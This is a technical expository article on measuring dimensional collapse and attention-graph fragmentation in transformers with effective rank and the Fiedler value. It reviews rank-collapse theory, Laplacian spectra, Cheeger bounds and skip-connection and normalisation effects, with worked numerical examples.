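# Dimensional collapse and attention-graph fragmentation in transformers: what effective rank and the Fiedler value show about model failure

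## What effective rank and the Fiedler value measure

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). It updates those vectors layer by layer, using attention weights that determine how much each token's vector depends on the others. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the vectors use. The Fiedler value measures how strongly connected the tokens are when they are treated as points in a network, with the attention weights as links.

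Some researchers have proposed that a low value of either number is an internal sign that a model is failing. Dimensional collapse is the usual name for vectors occupying far fewer directions than the space offers. Fragmentation means that the network of tokens has split into separate pieces or is close to doing so. Both numbers are older than transformers. Effective rank comes from signal processing, and the Fiedler value comes from a 1973 paper in pure graph theory.

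Measuring effective rank or the Fiedler value can show that a low value occurs in a model. Showing that low values accompany wrong answers requires comparing cases where the model succeeds with cases where it fails. Showing that they cause the wrong answers requires an intervention that changes the value and as little else as possible. Researchers easily move from one claim to the next without the extra evidence, perhaps because "rank" and "connectivity" already sound like explanations.

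### The parts of a transformer that matter here

At each layer, a transformer has a vector of d numbers for each of the N input tokens, called the token's representation. These vectors are the rows of an N × d matrix X, and effective rank is a property of X.

Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. An attention block has several parallel heads. For each token, a head computes a score for every token it can attend to, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average vectors derived from the tokens' representations. The weights form the head's attention matrix A, where A_ij is the weight token i gives to token j, so each row sums to 1.

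Models that generate text from left to right, such as the GPT family, use a causal mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every entry above the diagonal of A is zero. BERT, an older model for analysing text, has no such mask, and its tokens attend in both directions.

A skip connection carries the representation past each block unchanged, and the block adds its output to it. A token's representation therefore keeps the information from earlier layers even when attention adds nothing useful in the current one.

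The remaining part is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector. Most current models apply it just before each block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale, though a common variant omits the subtraction. The blocks then respond to a vector's direction and hardly at all to its length. Because layer normalisation works on one token at a time, it does not remove what the tokens have in common, which matters for effective rank.

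### Effective rank, step by step

The N rows of X can be viewed as a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. The first singular value, σ₁, measures how far the cloud extends from the origin along the direction in which it extends most. The second, σ₂, measures the same for the direction in which it extends most at right angles to the first, and so on. The ordinary rank of X is the number of nonzero singular values. This is nearly useless for measured data, because a little noise makes almost every singular value slightly positive. Counting only the values above a cutoff such as 0.01 makes the result depend on the choice of cutoff.

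In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, started from a different complaint. They wanted to tune the parameters of a signal-processing problem until a matrix lost rank, and a quantity that jumps between whole numbers gives a numerical optimiser nothing to follow. Their continuous replacement takes three steps:

1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.
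2. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one share holds everything and reaches ln k when k shares are equal.
3. Take the exponential, exp(H), which turns the entropy back into a count.

For a matrix with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.94, so the effective rank is 2.56. This is lower than the ordinary rank of 4 because one of the four directions in use dominates.

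Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only when a single singular value is non-zero, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same size. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant or rotating it doesn't change the effective rank. Their example is a 4 × 4 matrix in which a parameter ρ sets how strongly the entries correlate. At ρ = 0, the rank and the effective rank are both 4. The effective rank falls to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, while the ordinary rank stays at 4 until ρ reaches 1.

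They also used a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell to interpret the number. Suppose many independent random vectors, whose variances along the different directions are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, are multiplied together component by component. The product is in a very high-dimensional space, but only some of the dimensions contribute noticeably to it. The number of dimensions that matter, averaged over the vectors in the product, tends to exp(H). This argument treats the singular values as variances, which causes much of the confusion about how to compute the number for a transformer.

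### Variants under similar names

The effective rank formula can be applied to the matrix of representations X or to the covariance matrix of the same data. For X, it uses the singular values directly. For the covariance matrix, or its uncentred equivalent XᵀX, it uses the squares of those values, because the variance along a direction is proportional to the square of the singular value. Both results are effective ranks under the 2007 definition, but of different matrices, and squaring widens the gap between the largest value and the rest. In the example, a ratio of 7 to 1 becomes 49 to 1, and the effective rank falls from 2.56 to 1.33.

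The participation ratio and the stable rank also use the squared singular values. The participation ratio divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. The stable rank divides their sum by the largest of them, so it depends even more on the top direction.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value for 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero σ | 4 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of σ / Σσ | 2.56 |
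| Squared sum over sum of squares | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 1.92 |
| Effective rank from squared values | exponential of the entropy of σ² / Σσ² | 1.33 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.12 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.06 |

Measures meant to count directions thus give values from 1.06 to 2.56 for the same matrix. If one paper reports an effective rank of 1.3 and another reports 2.6, readers need to know which formula each paper used to tell whether the models differ.

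Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Rethinking Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Deidda and colleagues, 2025) uses "numerical rank" for what the table lists as stable rank, and "stable rank" for the square of the sum divided by the sum of squares, which is 1.92 here. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, a LessWrong post on the geometry of GPT-2, BERT and the related model ALBERT, includes a correction to its formula, because a draft had given it with squared values while the code behind the results used unsquared ones.

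Effective rank is better than stable rank at detecting small variation outside the main direction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in a study of graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a given graph. They study oversmoothing, the tendency of the nodes' feature vectors to grow alike as the network gets deeper. In a toy example, they place 50 points in a plane. When all the points lie on one line through the origin, the effective rank and the stable rank are both exactly 1. Moving a single point off the line raises the effective rank to 1.36 but the stable rank only to 1.01. For points scattered uniformly, the effective rank is 1.99 and the stable rank is 1.78. Stable rank is more suitable for judging whether one direction dominates. Both measures are valid, but a threshold worked out for one does not apply to the other.

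### Which vectors go into the matrix

The meaning of effective rank also depends on what the rows of X represent. If they are the tokens of one sequence, a low effective rank means that the representations of those tokens have become alike. If they are one vector per input, such as the last token's representation, collected over a dataset, a low value means that the representations of different texts have become alike. The two values can differ greatly. If all the tokens in each text end up at a single point, but a different point for each text, the effective rank is 1 within any sequence but may be in the hundreds over the dataset. Theorists use "rank collapse" for the extreme case in which all the token representations in a sequence point in one direction, so measurements over a dataset are only indirect evidence of it. Effective rank also cannot exceed the smaller of N and d, so a sentence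 of 20 tokens cannot have an effective rank above 20 in any model.

Centring the data, which means subtracting the average row from every row before computing singular values, matters just as much. Statisticians normally do this. Del Giudice (2020), for example, defines effective dimensionality for use in psychology from a correlation or covariance matrix, both of which already have the averages removed. The result is the number of equally strong, independent dimensions that would be equivalent to the data. Calculations on transformer representations often skip centring.

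The earlier example shows how much centring can change the result. Take four tokens, each the sum of a shared vector of length √12 and a private vector of length 1, where all five vectors are at right angles to one another. The matrix of these tokens has singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1. Any two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so they point in nearly the same direction, and the stable rank of 1.06 suggests collapse. After the average is subtracted, the singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and every measure in the table gives 3, the highest value possible for four centred points. The results differ this much because centring removes what the tokens share, which mostly determines the uncentred value, and leaves how they differ.

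Length has a similar effect. If eleven token vectors are at right angles to one another, ten of length 1 and one of length 100, the effective rank of the raw matrix is 1.67. Scaling every vector to length 1 raises it to 11. The LessWrong post computes both versions. It treats the scaled version as the right measure of how far directions spread, and uses the raw version as a cautious test for layers that have collapsed too far for its other statistics to be meaningful. Layer normalisation discards most of the information in a vector's length before the next block uses the vector, so the scaled version is usually closer to the information available to the model.

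### The Laplacian and the Fiedler value

The Fiedler value is computed from a graph, which is a set of nodes with a weight wᵢⱼ on the link between each pair. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights on its links. The Laplacian of the graph is L = D − W, where W is the matrix of weights and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees.

If each node i is assigned a number fᵢ, then fᵀLf equals the sum, over all links, of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)². The sum is small when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers. It is zero when every node has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the smallest value the sum can take when the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. These conditions rule out giving every node the same number.

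If the graph is in two pieces, we can give every node in one piece the same positive number and every node in the other the same negative number. No link then joins nodes with different numbers, so the sum is zero and so is λ₂. Fiedler (1973) showed in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs* that λ₂ is zero exactly when the graph is not connected. He named λ₂ the algebraic connectivity, and later authors called it the Fiedler value. *The Laplacian Spectrum of Graphs* (Mohar, 1991) gives the more general result that the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

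For a connected graph, λ₂ is above zero, and its size indicates how well connected the graph is. For 100 nodes with links of weight 1, Fiedler's formulas give a value of 100 when every node is linked to every other, 1 for a star (one hub linked to all the rest) and about 0.001 for a path (the nodes linked in a line). Cutting one link disconnects either the star or the path. The path's lower value reflects the fact that cutting its middle link splits the nodes into two groups of 50, while cutting a link in the star separates only one node.

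### From attention matrices to a graph

Attention has a direction, so an attention matrix must be made symmetric before it can be treated as a graph of this kind. For example, token 5 may attend strongly to token 2 while token 2 does not attend to token 5 at all. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), which uses attention graphs to judge mathematical proofs, follows a now-common method. It averages each attention matrix with its transpose, W = ½(A + Aᵀ), so that the link between two tokens is the mean of the attention in the two directions. It then averages the resulting matrices over the heads of a layer, forms the Laplacian, and takes its second-smallest eigenvalue, which gives one Fiedler value per layer.

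A small example has four tokens in two pairs. Each token gives weight b to each token of the other pair and splits the rest equally between itself and its partner. The matrix is already symmetric, so the averaging does not change it. The minimizing assignment gives +½ to each token in one pair and −½ to each token in the other. Four links of weight b run between the pairs, each with a squared difference of 1, and every other link has a difference of 0, so λ₂ = 4b for b up to ¼.

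| b | Share of each token's attention that crosses between the pairs | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (uniform attention) | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

Ordinary attention never reaches the limit in the last row. The function that converts scores into weights gives every permitted token a positive weight, however small, and a causal mask lets every token attend to the first one. The attention graph of a real model is therefore always connected, barring numerical rounding. Fragmentation can only mean that λ₂ is close to zero, and Fiedler's theorem doesn't specify how close it must be.

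Each step of the recipe also loses information. Averaging over heads can hide fragmentation. Suppose one head links token 1 with 2 and token 3 with 4, with b = 0, and a second head links 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 in the same way. Each head has a Fiedler value of 0, but their average is a ring of four tokens with a Fiedler value of 0.5. The Fiedler value of an averaged layer can therefore be larger than the average of its heads' Fiedler values, and it is never smaller. Noël weights the heads by their total attention instead of equally, but each row of an attention matrix sums to 1, so every head's total is N and the weighting reduces to a plain average.

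Losing the direction of attention matters more, because the Fiedler value can be high even when most tokens exchange no information. Suppose every token in a causal model attends only to the first token. No information passes between the others, yet the symmetrised graph is a star with links of weight ½, and its Fiedler value is 0.5. For a long text, that is almost the highest value a causal model can reach. Fiedler proved that λ₂ is at most n/(n − 1) times the smallest degree in a graph of n nodes, and the last token's links to the others can total at most ½ because no other token attends to it. The pattern is plausible because many trained models have an attention sink, a token, often the first, that receives a large share of all attention.

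The same inequality shows that a single weakly linked token can make λ₂ low without the text being divided. If the last token gives 98% of its attention to itself, its links to the other tokens total only 0.01. That lowers λ₂ to about 0.01, even if the other tokens are firmly linked to one another.

### Normalisation and the Cheeger inequality

The last choice is whether to normalise the Laplacian. In the unnormalised form, D − W, a token that attracts a lot of attention has a large degree and a correspondingly large influence. The normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), scales each link by the degrees of the tokens at its ends, and its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2. The random-walk Laplacian, I − D⁻¹W, has the same eigenvalues as the normalised one, so choosing between those two doesn't change λ₂. An earlier paper, *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing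 in Transformers* (Noël, 2025), compares active and passive sentences in 20 languages. It warns that such choices materially affect the conclusions, and reports checks with more than one version.

In the four-token example, every degree is 1 and the two Laplacians agree, provided the degree includes the attention a token gives to itself. This attention adds the same amount to D and W, so it cancels in D − W, but it still affects the normalised Laplacian. If the analyst deletes the diagonal first, as some graph software does by default, the normalised value at b = 0.1 is 0.67 instead of 0.4. One group's normalised Fiedler value could therefore be two thirds higher than another's for the same model and text.

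What normalisation buys is a clean answer to the question that Fiedler's theorem leaves open, namely what a small but positive λ₂ guarantees. Split the tokens into two groups. Add up the weights of the links that run between them, and divide by the total degree of whichever group has the smaller total. The lowest ratio that any split achieves is the Cheeger constant h, and it is low when some sizeable part of the graph has only weak ties to the rest. Chung, in *Laplacians of graphs and Cheeger inequalities*, proves for the normalised Laplacian that

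2h ≥ λ₂ ≥ h²/2,

and extends the result to weighted graphs with self-links, which covers symmetrised attention. The inequality carries the name of Jeff Cheeger, who proved a version for curved surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives in 1970; according to the lecture notes *Cheeger's Inequality*, several papers of the 1980s established it for graphs.

The left half means that a large Fiedler value rules out a bottleneck, and the right half means that a small one guarantees a bottleneck, though it may be looser than the value suggests. For the two pairs at b = 0.01, the best split is between the pairs, with h = 0.02. Since λ₂ is 0.04, the left half holds with equality. From λ₂ alone, we could conclude only that h was between 0.02 and 0.28. At the upper end of that range, more than a quarter of the smaller group's total link weight would run across the divide, which is too much to call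 the graph fragmented.

For the unnormalised Laplacian the guarantee needs one more quantity. Mohar (1997), in *Some Applications of Laplace Eigenvalues of Graphs*, divides the weight of a split by the number of nodes in the smaller group, not by their total degree, and calls the lowest such ratio the isoperimetric number i. The bounds are then

λ₂/2 ≤ i ≤ √((2Δ − λ₂)λ₂),

where Δ is the largest degree in the graph. With an attention sink, Δ grows with the length of the text. At Δ = 50 and λ₂ = 0.01, the upper bound on i is 1.0, as much as the average token's entire link weight, so the small Fiedler value guarantees nothing. Much of the work on transformers, including both of Noël's papers, takes the unnormalised version as its default. For those results the Cheeger inequality gives far less support to the step from "low λ₂" to "bottleneck" than a passing citation would suggest.

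### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a low effective rank means the model has lost the information that distinguishes one token from another. Attention averages the token vectors, which makes them more alike. Zhang and colleagues make a similar proposal for graph networks, redefining oversmoothing as a drift towards low rank and taking a small effective rank as a sign of a poorly designed network.

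The argument is sound, or nearly so, when the effective rank is exactly 1, because all the vectors are then multiples of a single vector and layer normalisation removes most of what could still distinguish them. It is much less secure when the effective rank is somewhat above 1. The four tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.92 had a stable rank of 1.06, yet a later layer that ignored the shared direction would recover four distinct vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models do anything like this.

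The second hypothesis is that a low Fiedler value (λ₂) means information cannot cross the sequence. A premise at the beginning of a text, for example, would never reach the conclusion at the end. Noël takes a higher λ₂ as a sign of more efficient information flow, and so expected valid proofs to produce well-connected attention graphs and invalid ones to show irregularities.

The Fiedler value describes only one layer at a time, but information can travel through many layers. Suppose the two pairings from the two-headed example occur in successive layers, so that the first layer links token 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second links 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each layer has a Fiedler value of 0. But skip connections preserve what the tokens gathered in the first layer, so after the second layer every token has received information from all four.

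## The mathematics of repeated averaging

A stack of attention layers makes the tokens alike at a rate that depends on how well the attention weights connect them. The Fiedler value is therefore related to the effective rank, and in the simplest case the relation is exact.

### From the Fiedler value to the speed of collapse

Suppose the attention matrix W is symmetric and the same in every layer, and each layer only replaces X with WX. This model omits skip connections, layer normalisation, feed-forward blocks and the value matrix, a learned matrix that transforms each vector before a head averages it. Each row of W sums to 1, so every token has degree 1 and the Laplacian is L = I − W. An eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ is therefore an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1 − λ.

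The first of these eigenvectors gives every token the same number. Its eigenvalue in W is 1, so the average of the tokens passes through every layer unchanged. Each remaining eigenvector describes a way in which the tokens differ, and each layer multiplies that difference by the eigenvector's value of 1 − λ. The difference corresponding to the Fiedler value, λ₂, shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ₂ per layer. This is the slowest decay unless W has a negative eigenvalue with a larger absolute value than 1 − λ₂, which can happen when tokens attend mostly to each other rather than to themselves.

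In the earlier example of four tokens in two pairs, λ₂ = 4b. The difference between the two tokens of a pair vanishes after one layer, because both compute the same average. The difference between the pairs lasts longer, because each layer leaves a fraction 1 − λ₂ of it. Ten layers leave 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 of the difference when λ₂ = 0.4, and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66 when λ₂ = 0.04.

A skip connection of equal weight changes the layer to X + WX. The average then doubles at each layer while the difference between the pairs grows by a factor of 1.6. The ratio of the difference to the average is therefore multiplied by 0.8 at each layer, or by about 0.11 over ten layers. The skip connection also removes the exception for negative eigenvalues, because (1 + μ)/2 cannot be negative for an eigenvalue μ of W.

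The last column of the table starts from four mutually perpendicular unit vectors, which have an effective rank of 4.

| λ₂ | Skip connection | Factor per layer | Difference left after ten layers | Effective rank after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.6 | 0.006 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | equal weight | 0.8 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| 0.04 | none | 0.96 | 0.66 | 1.96 |
| 0.04 | equal weight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
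| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

Strong connectivity therefore speeds up rank collapse, and weak connectivity slows it down. Dimensional collapse results from too much mixing, whereas fragmentation results from too little. If the graph is in k separate pieces, W has k eigenvalues equal to 1, each piece settles on its own average, and up to k directions survive at any depth.

In this model, a high λ₂ makes even the slowest-fading difference between tokens fade, and usually all the others with it, but a low λ₂ does not guarantee a high effective rank. It means that one difference persists, while the others may still fade. If 100 tokens form two separate groups, each thoroughly mixed inside, the Fiedler value is 0 and the effective rank still soon falls to 2 or less.

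Graph neural network researchers already knew about this trade-off. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) treats rank collapse as the transformer's version of oversmoothing and discusses it alongside over-squashing, in which too much information has to pass through a few links and into vectors of fixed size. Researchers use the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian as a proxy for over-squashing, and they add links to the graph to raise it. By the derivation above, those links also make the nodes' vectors converge sooner. Researchers usually limit oversmoothing by keeping the network shallow. Graph networks rarely have more than six layers, as Lee notes, while language models have dozens.

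### Where the formula stops working

A causal mask breaks the symmetry of the attention matrix A by setting every entry above the diagonal to zero. The eigenvalues of A are then its diagonal entries, which are the weights the tokens give to themselves. The eventual rate of collapse therefore depends on these weights, and the Fiedler value of the symmetrised graph can be a poor estimate of it.

Suppose every token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to the first token. Each layer then multiplies a token's distance from the first token by 0.6, so after ten layers 0.006 of the original distance remains. The symmetrised graph is a star with links of weight 0.2 and a Fiedler value of 0.2. The formula would give a factor of 0.8 per layer and leave 0.11 of the distance after ten layers, about eighteen times the correct value.

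The value matrix can also keep the difference between the two pairs from fading. If it stretches the direction of that difference 1.67 times as much as the direction of the average, it cancels the factor of 0.6. Value matrices change the effect of attention sinks too. Without them, a sink that every token attends to pulls all the tokens together. Lee reports a suggestion from the literature that sinks instead slow mixing. The reason is that trained models tend to give sink tokens very small value vectors, so attention to them adds almost nothing to the average.

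### Pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially

Each transformer layer computes its attention weights from the vectors it receives. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves a result about such layers without skip connections or feed-forward blocks. It tracks the residual, which is X minus the closest matrix whose rows are all identical. The residual is zero when all the tokens have the same vector.

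Let r be the size of the residual at the input, L the number of layers and H the number of heads per layer. Dong and colleagues showed that the residual at the output is at most

c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L), with c = 4wH/√d_qk,

where w is an upper limit on the combined size of the weight matrices in a head, and d_qk is the length of the query and key vectors, whose products give the attention scores. The formula is easier to read one layer at a time: each layer turns a residual of r into at most c·r³. With c = 0.5 and r = 1, the bound falls to 0.5, then 0.06, then 0.0001. In the symmetric example each layer removed the same fraction of the difference. Here each layer removes a larger fraction than the one before, which is why the authors call the loss doubly exponential.

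The cube arises because similar tokens have similar attention weights, so averaging makes them more similar. An attention score is a product of two token vectors, and adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. The rows of the attention matrix can therefore differ only through the parts of the vectors that differ, and those parts enter the product twice. If the tokens differ by about r, the rows differ by about r². Identical rows would produce identical averages, so the difference left after averaging is about the difference between rows, r², times the difference between tokens, r, or r³.

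The theorem's bound shrinks only while c·r² is below 1. With c = 0.5 and r = 2, the bound rises from 2 to 4 in the first layer, so it does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues give the condition as 4wH < √d_qk for inputs with a small residual, but they found collapse well outside that range. They removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through them, and saw the residual drop rapidly in all three models, both before and after training. Leaving the feed-forward blocks in place did not seem to help. Dong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that, because without skip connections the trained blocks received inputs unlike any from their training. The same warning applies to all the results from the trained models.

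To explain why real transformers escape this collapse, Dong and colleagues start from the fact that skip connections make the output a sum over paths. Each path goes through or around each layer, and one path goes around all of them, carrying the input through unchanged. To see which paths matter, they trained small models on three tasks (memorising labels, sorting letters and finding a convex hull) and then used only paths of a chosen length. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing.

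They proved a modest result about skip connections. For infinitely many settings of the weights, the residual never shrinks, at any depth. The simplest sets all the value matrices to zero, so that attention contributes nothing. Collapse is therefore avoidable with skip connections, but avoiding it by switching attention off gains little. They left a tight lower bound on the residual as an open problem.

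### Masks and layer normalisation

The proof by Dong and colleagues needs every token to attend to every other, which rules out the causal mask of GPT-style models. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, removed that restriction. They treat the mask as a directed graph and ask only that some token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. In a causal model the first token does this in one step. If the query, key and value matrices stay bounded, the differences between tokens after t layers are at most

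C(1 − ε^ρ)^(t/ρ),

where C is a constant, ε is the smallest weight on any permitted link, and ρ is the graph's radius, the number of steps the best-placed token needs to reach the most distant one. With ε = 0.1 and a radius of 1, the bound shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per layer. With a radius of 3, the factor is 0.9997.

This is the nearest counterpart of 1 − λ₂ that accounts for the direction of attention, and it leads to the same conclusion. Local attention, which increases the radius, and focused attention, which lowers ε, both weaken the guarantee of collapse. A weaker upper bound doesn't prove that collapse is slower, but Wu and colleagues also ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through attention-only versions of BERT with four masks. The more local masks slowed convergence.

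Dong and colleagues had argued that layer normalisation plays no role, since the value matrix could absorb its rescaling. Wu and colleagues point out an error in that argument. Layer normalisation rescales each token, which means multiplying X from the left, but the value matrix multiplies X from the right, so it cannot absorb the rescaling.

The result that replaces the old claim depends on the value matrices. If they are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect vectors), the tokens still converge exponentially to one point, under conditions on the mask and the input. A separate theory of tokens clustering on a sphere had reached a similar result for a special case. With other value matrices, the tokens can stay apart forever.

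The smallest example has two tokens in a plane and a causal mask. The first token is at (0, 1). The second attends equally to both tokens, and the value matrix turns (x, y) into (x, 2x + y). If the second token is at (−0.5, −0.87), its average with the first is (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix moves this to (−0.25, −0.43), and rescaling to length 1 returns it to (−0.5, −0.87). Attention pulls the token towards its neighbour, the value matrix pushes it back, and rescaling restores the length lost in averaging. Wu and colleagues extend the construction to more tokens and show that, for suitable weights, the tokens can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full.

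But they chose those weights by hand, and in simulations only a fairly small range of starting points led to the high-rank arrangements. In randomly initialised BERT models, a less contrived setting, adding layer normalisation to pure attention was enough to keep the differences between tokens steady and well above zero.

### Long inputs and the spectral gap

Collapse can also come from increasing the number of tokens, T, even in a single layer. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) studied one attention layer with random weights as T grows. For input vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, they proved that the largest singular value of the attention matrix tends to 1 while the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the difference between them, called the spectral gap, grows. Such a matrix is a uniform average over all the tokens plus a random remainder that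 has a much smaller effect in any one direction.

From this they derived what they call rank collapse in width: the stable rank of the tokens' covariance matrix XXᵀ tends to 1 as the text gets longer. (They do not centre it.) The choice of measure is doing a lot of work in this result. By their scaling, the layer's output has one singular value of order √T and the rest of order 1. Take 1,024 tokens, with one singular value of 32 and 1,023 equal to 1:

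| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of XXᵀ | 1.001 |
| Stable rank of X | 2.0 |
| Effective rank of X | 950 |

Two typical tokens in this illustration would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. One direction dominates, but the tokens are far from identical, and the effective rank shows almost no collapse. Different measures of rank collapse therefore disagree for a single wide layer of this kind. *KiteNorm* (2026), a paper on stabilising transformer training, reports that such measures behave similarly in practice, which may hold for collapse with depth, where all the differences between tokens fade together.

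As a remedy, Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the uniform average. The stable rank of the covariance then grows in proportion to T, and collapse with depth slows down. It doesn't stop, because multiplying by one random value matrix after another is enough to favour a few directions. When they replaced the attention matrix with the identity as a control, so that no token received anything from any other, the stable rank still fell with depth. A falling rank therefore doesn't prove that attention has mixed the tokens.

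### Too even or too concentrated

The results so far describe attention that spreads too widely. In the opposite failure, attention entropy collapse, each token's attention concentrates on one or a few tokens. Zhai and colleagues linked this collapse to unstable training in 2023. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, derived both failures from one quantity, the spread of the attention scores before training begins.

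They write the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln T) and let both T and the length of the vectors go to infinity. A row of attention weights then has the same form as a model from statistical physics, the random energy model, in which a system occupies states with random energies. That model has a sharp transition, and so does attention. For vectors normalised to a standard length and with an average cosine similarity of ρ, the critical value is

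β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ)).

Below β_c, no single weight matters, so the layer returns nearly the same average for every token and the cosine similarity jumps to 1. Above β_c, a handful of weights dominate each row. Giorlandino and Goldt measure this concentration by the sum of the squared weights in a row, which is 1/T for perfectly even attention and 1 for attention to a single token. Above β_c, this sum tends to 1 − β_c/β. When β is twice β_c, it is 0.5, as if each token attended to about two others.

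For unrelated tokens, β_c is √2, which corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7 at T = 1,024. Common initialisation schemes produce a standard deviation well below 1, so an untrained transformer normally starts well within the even phase. Because real inputs are finite, the authors expect departures from the theory to begin at about half of β_c, which blurs the transition.

Concentrated attention preserves differences between tokens for one layer, but in a deep network without skip connections the tokens still become identical, because the threshold β_c rises as they grow more similar. With β = 4 and an initial cosine similarity of 0.5, Giorlandino and Goldt's formulas give similarities of 0.67, 0.84 and 0.98 after the first three layers. By then β_c is above 9, so the network is in the even phase, and the next layer raises the similarity to 1.

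Attention entropy collapse also differs from fragmentation, although both involve too little mixing in some sense. If every token attends only to itself, the entropy and the Fiedler value are both zero, and the tokens don't mix. If every token attends only to the first token, the entropy is still zero, but the Fiedler value is 0.5, as in the earlier star example. Without a skip connection, all the tokens then become identical in one layer.

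The evenness of attention also affects learning. Giorlandino and Goldt credit Noci and colleagues (2022) with showing that the gradients of the query and key weights vanish once the tokens have collapsed. If all the vectors are the same, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the query and key weights has no effect on the output and training gets no signal about how to adjust them. Giorlandino and Goldt add that below β_c these gradients vanish for long inputs even when the tokens are still diverse.

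Small scores give no gradient and large ones give frozen, arbitrary attention, but skip connections make it possible to train from small scores. The token embeddings receive a gradient through these connections from the first step, and the first update already breaks the regular geometry on which the vanishing result depends. The paper recommends starting with small query and key weights and a skip connection strong enough for the model's depth. In tests on 60-layer BERT-style models trained on short children's stories, models that started in either collapsed regime failed to train, and models that started in the recommended region succeeded.

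### What skip connections do and do not prevent

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that with skip connections in place, the token matrix keeps its rank even without feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks instead supply nonlinear features that attention cannot build efficiently. This disputes a common summary of Dong and colleagues, that attention destroys rank and feed-forward blocks restore it. In the accompanying experiment, BERT's token matrix had an average rank of 63.7 at layer 12. With the skip connections zeroed, the rank fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6.

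The theorem behind this is weaker than it sounds because, as written, it allows any number of exceptions. Under the theorem, attention with a skip connection raises the rank of "almost every" input whose rank is below the maximum. But "almost every" refers to volume in the space of all matrices of that size, where matrices below the maximum rank have zero volume. The collapsed state is one exception. If all the tokens have the same vector, attention returns the same average for each, the skip connection adds the same vector back, and the tokens remain identical.

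Cirrincione's results also concern exact rank. In the second row of the first table, the exact rank is still 4 after ten layers, while the effective rank has fallen to 1.39. Cirrincione shows that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves the number of independent directions among the tokens unchanged. Wu and colleagues show that it can alter where the tokens end up. These results are compatible because the tokens can keep full rank at every layer while drawing ever closer to a single direction.

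How fast the token vectors draw together depends on where the model applies normalisation. The original transformer normalised after adding each block's output to the skip connection, which is called Post-Norm. Most transformers now normalise just before each block, which is called Pre-Norm. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses causal models with random weights, skip connections and feed-forward blocks. It approximates attention by a plain average over all the tokens so far and measures token similarity t, the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies in their common average.

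When the text is long and t is not close to its minimum, their formula reduces to multiplying the odds t/(1 − t) by 1 + s at each attention block, where s is the squared size of the block's output divided by that of the skip path. Giorlandino and Goldt's equations for attention without a causal mask give the same rule when attention is even. Under the initialisation that Wang and colleagues use, s is 1/9 at every layer of a Post-Norm model. Over 48 layers the odds grow 157-fold, which takes t from 0.1 to 0.95. In a Pre-Norm model the skip path keeps growing because nothing rescales it, so s falls roughly as one over the layer number. If s starts at 1/9, the odds grow only 1.6-fold over the same depth and t reaches 0.15. The feed-forward block lowers t, but by at most about 0.011 per layer.

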